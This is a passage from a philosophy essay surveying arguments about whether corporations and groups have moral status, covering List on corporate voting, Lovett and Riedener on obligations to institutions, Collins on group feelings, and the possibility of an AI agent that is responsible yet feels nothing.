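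*Corporations and Voting* argues that if corporations are moral agents, they should have the right to vote, because everyone subject to the law should have an equal say in it. The paper presents this as a paradox for people who believe that corporations are moral agents. List can avoid the paradox by denying that being an agent is enough to have the right to vote.

People seem to owe some things to organisations. Lovett and Riedener's *Group agents and moral status* gives the example of someone who promises Oxford University to set up a degree course and then goes on holiday instead, which seems to wrong the university. Someone who had a happy childhood in an orphanage may owe it help years later, even if all its staff have changed. Yet Goldman Sachs has no right to vote, and breaking up Standard Oil was nothing like killing a person. Companies should have strong claims to votes and survival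 if agency is enough for moral status, but if experience is necessary, it is unclear how anyone could wrong a university.

Lovett and Riedener propose that we owe these things to the members. People have an interest in doing things well together, and breaking a promise to their university harms that interest. The orphanage's present staff have the same interest in its success, which explains why the debt is still owed to the orphanage. But on this account, taking part in a group is good for people only if they do so willingly. The account therefore implies that we have less reason to keep a promise to a company whose staff all wish they worked elsewhere, although breaking that promise seems just as wrong.

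Collins thinks groups can have feelings through their members. Suppose a university falls in the rankings. A lecturer who privately doesn't care about rankings may still feel humiliated while doing the job and seeing things from the university's point of view. Collins attributes this humiliation to the university, and concludes that it has a few moral rights of its own, such as a right against being publicly shamed.

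Collins argues, in part, that blame makes sense only if its target can feel something like remorse. Complex machines might meet List and Pettit's conditions for responsibility, but Collins thinks we shouldn't blame them, because they can't suffer. So if companies can be blameworthy, they must be able to feel remorse, and their members supply the feeling.

Collins accepts that there is only one feeling of humiliation, which occurs in the lecturer. The university contributes the judgement that rankings matter. But the lecturer suffers whether on duty or off, so it seems simpler to attribute any right against the shaming to the lecturer.

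### A responsible agent that feels nothing

Until now, every morally responsible individual has also mattered for their own sake. List thinks that AI could change this, as companies arguably already have. An AI system could be an agent, and even a responsible one, without any conscious experience. People could hold it responsible and give it limited rights where this benefited them, but they would owe it nothing for its own sake.

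List thinks conventional computers lack the kind of integration found in a mammal's cortex, though future computers built more like brains might have it. A company is much less likely to develop this integration, because its members would have to be as closely connected as the neurons in a brain.
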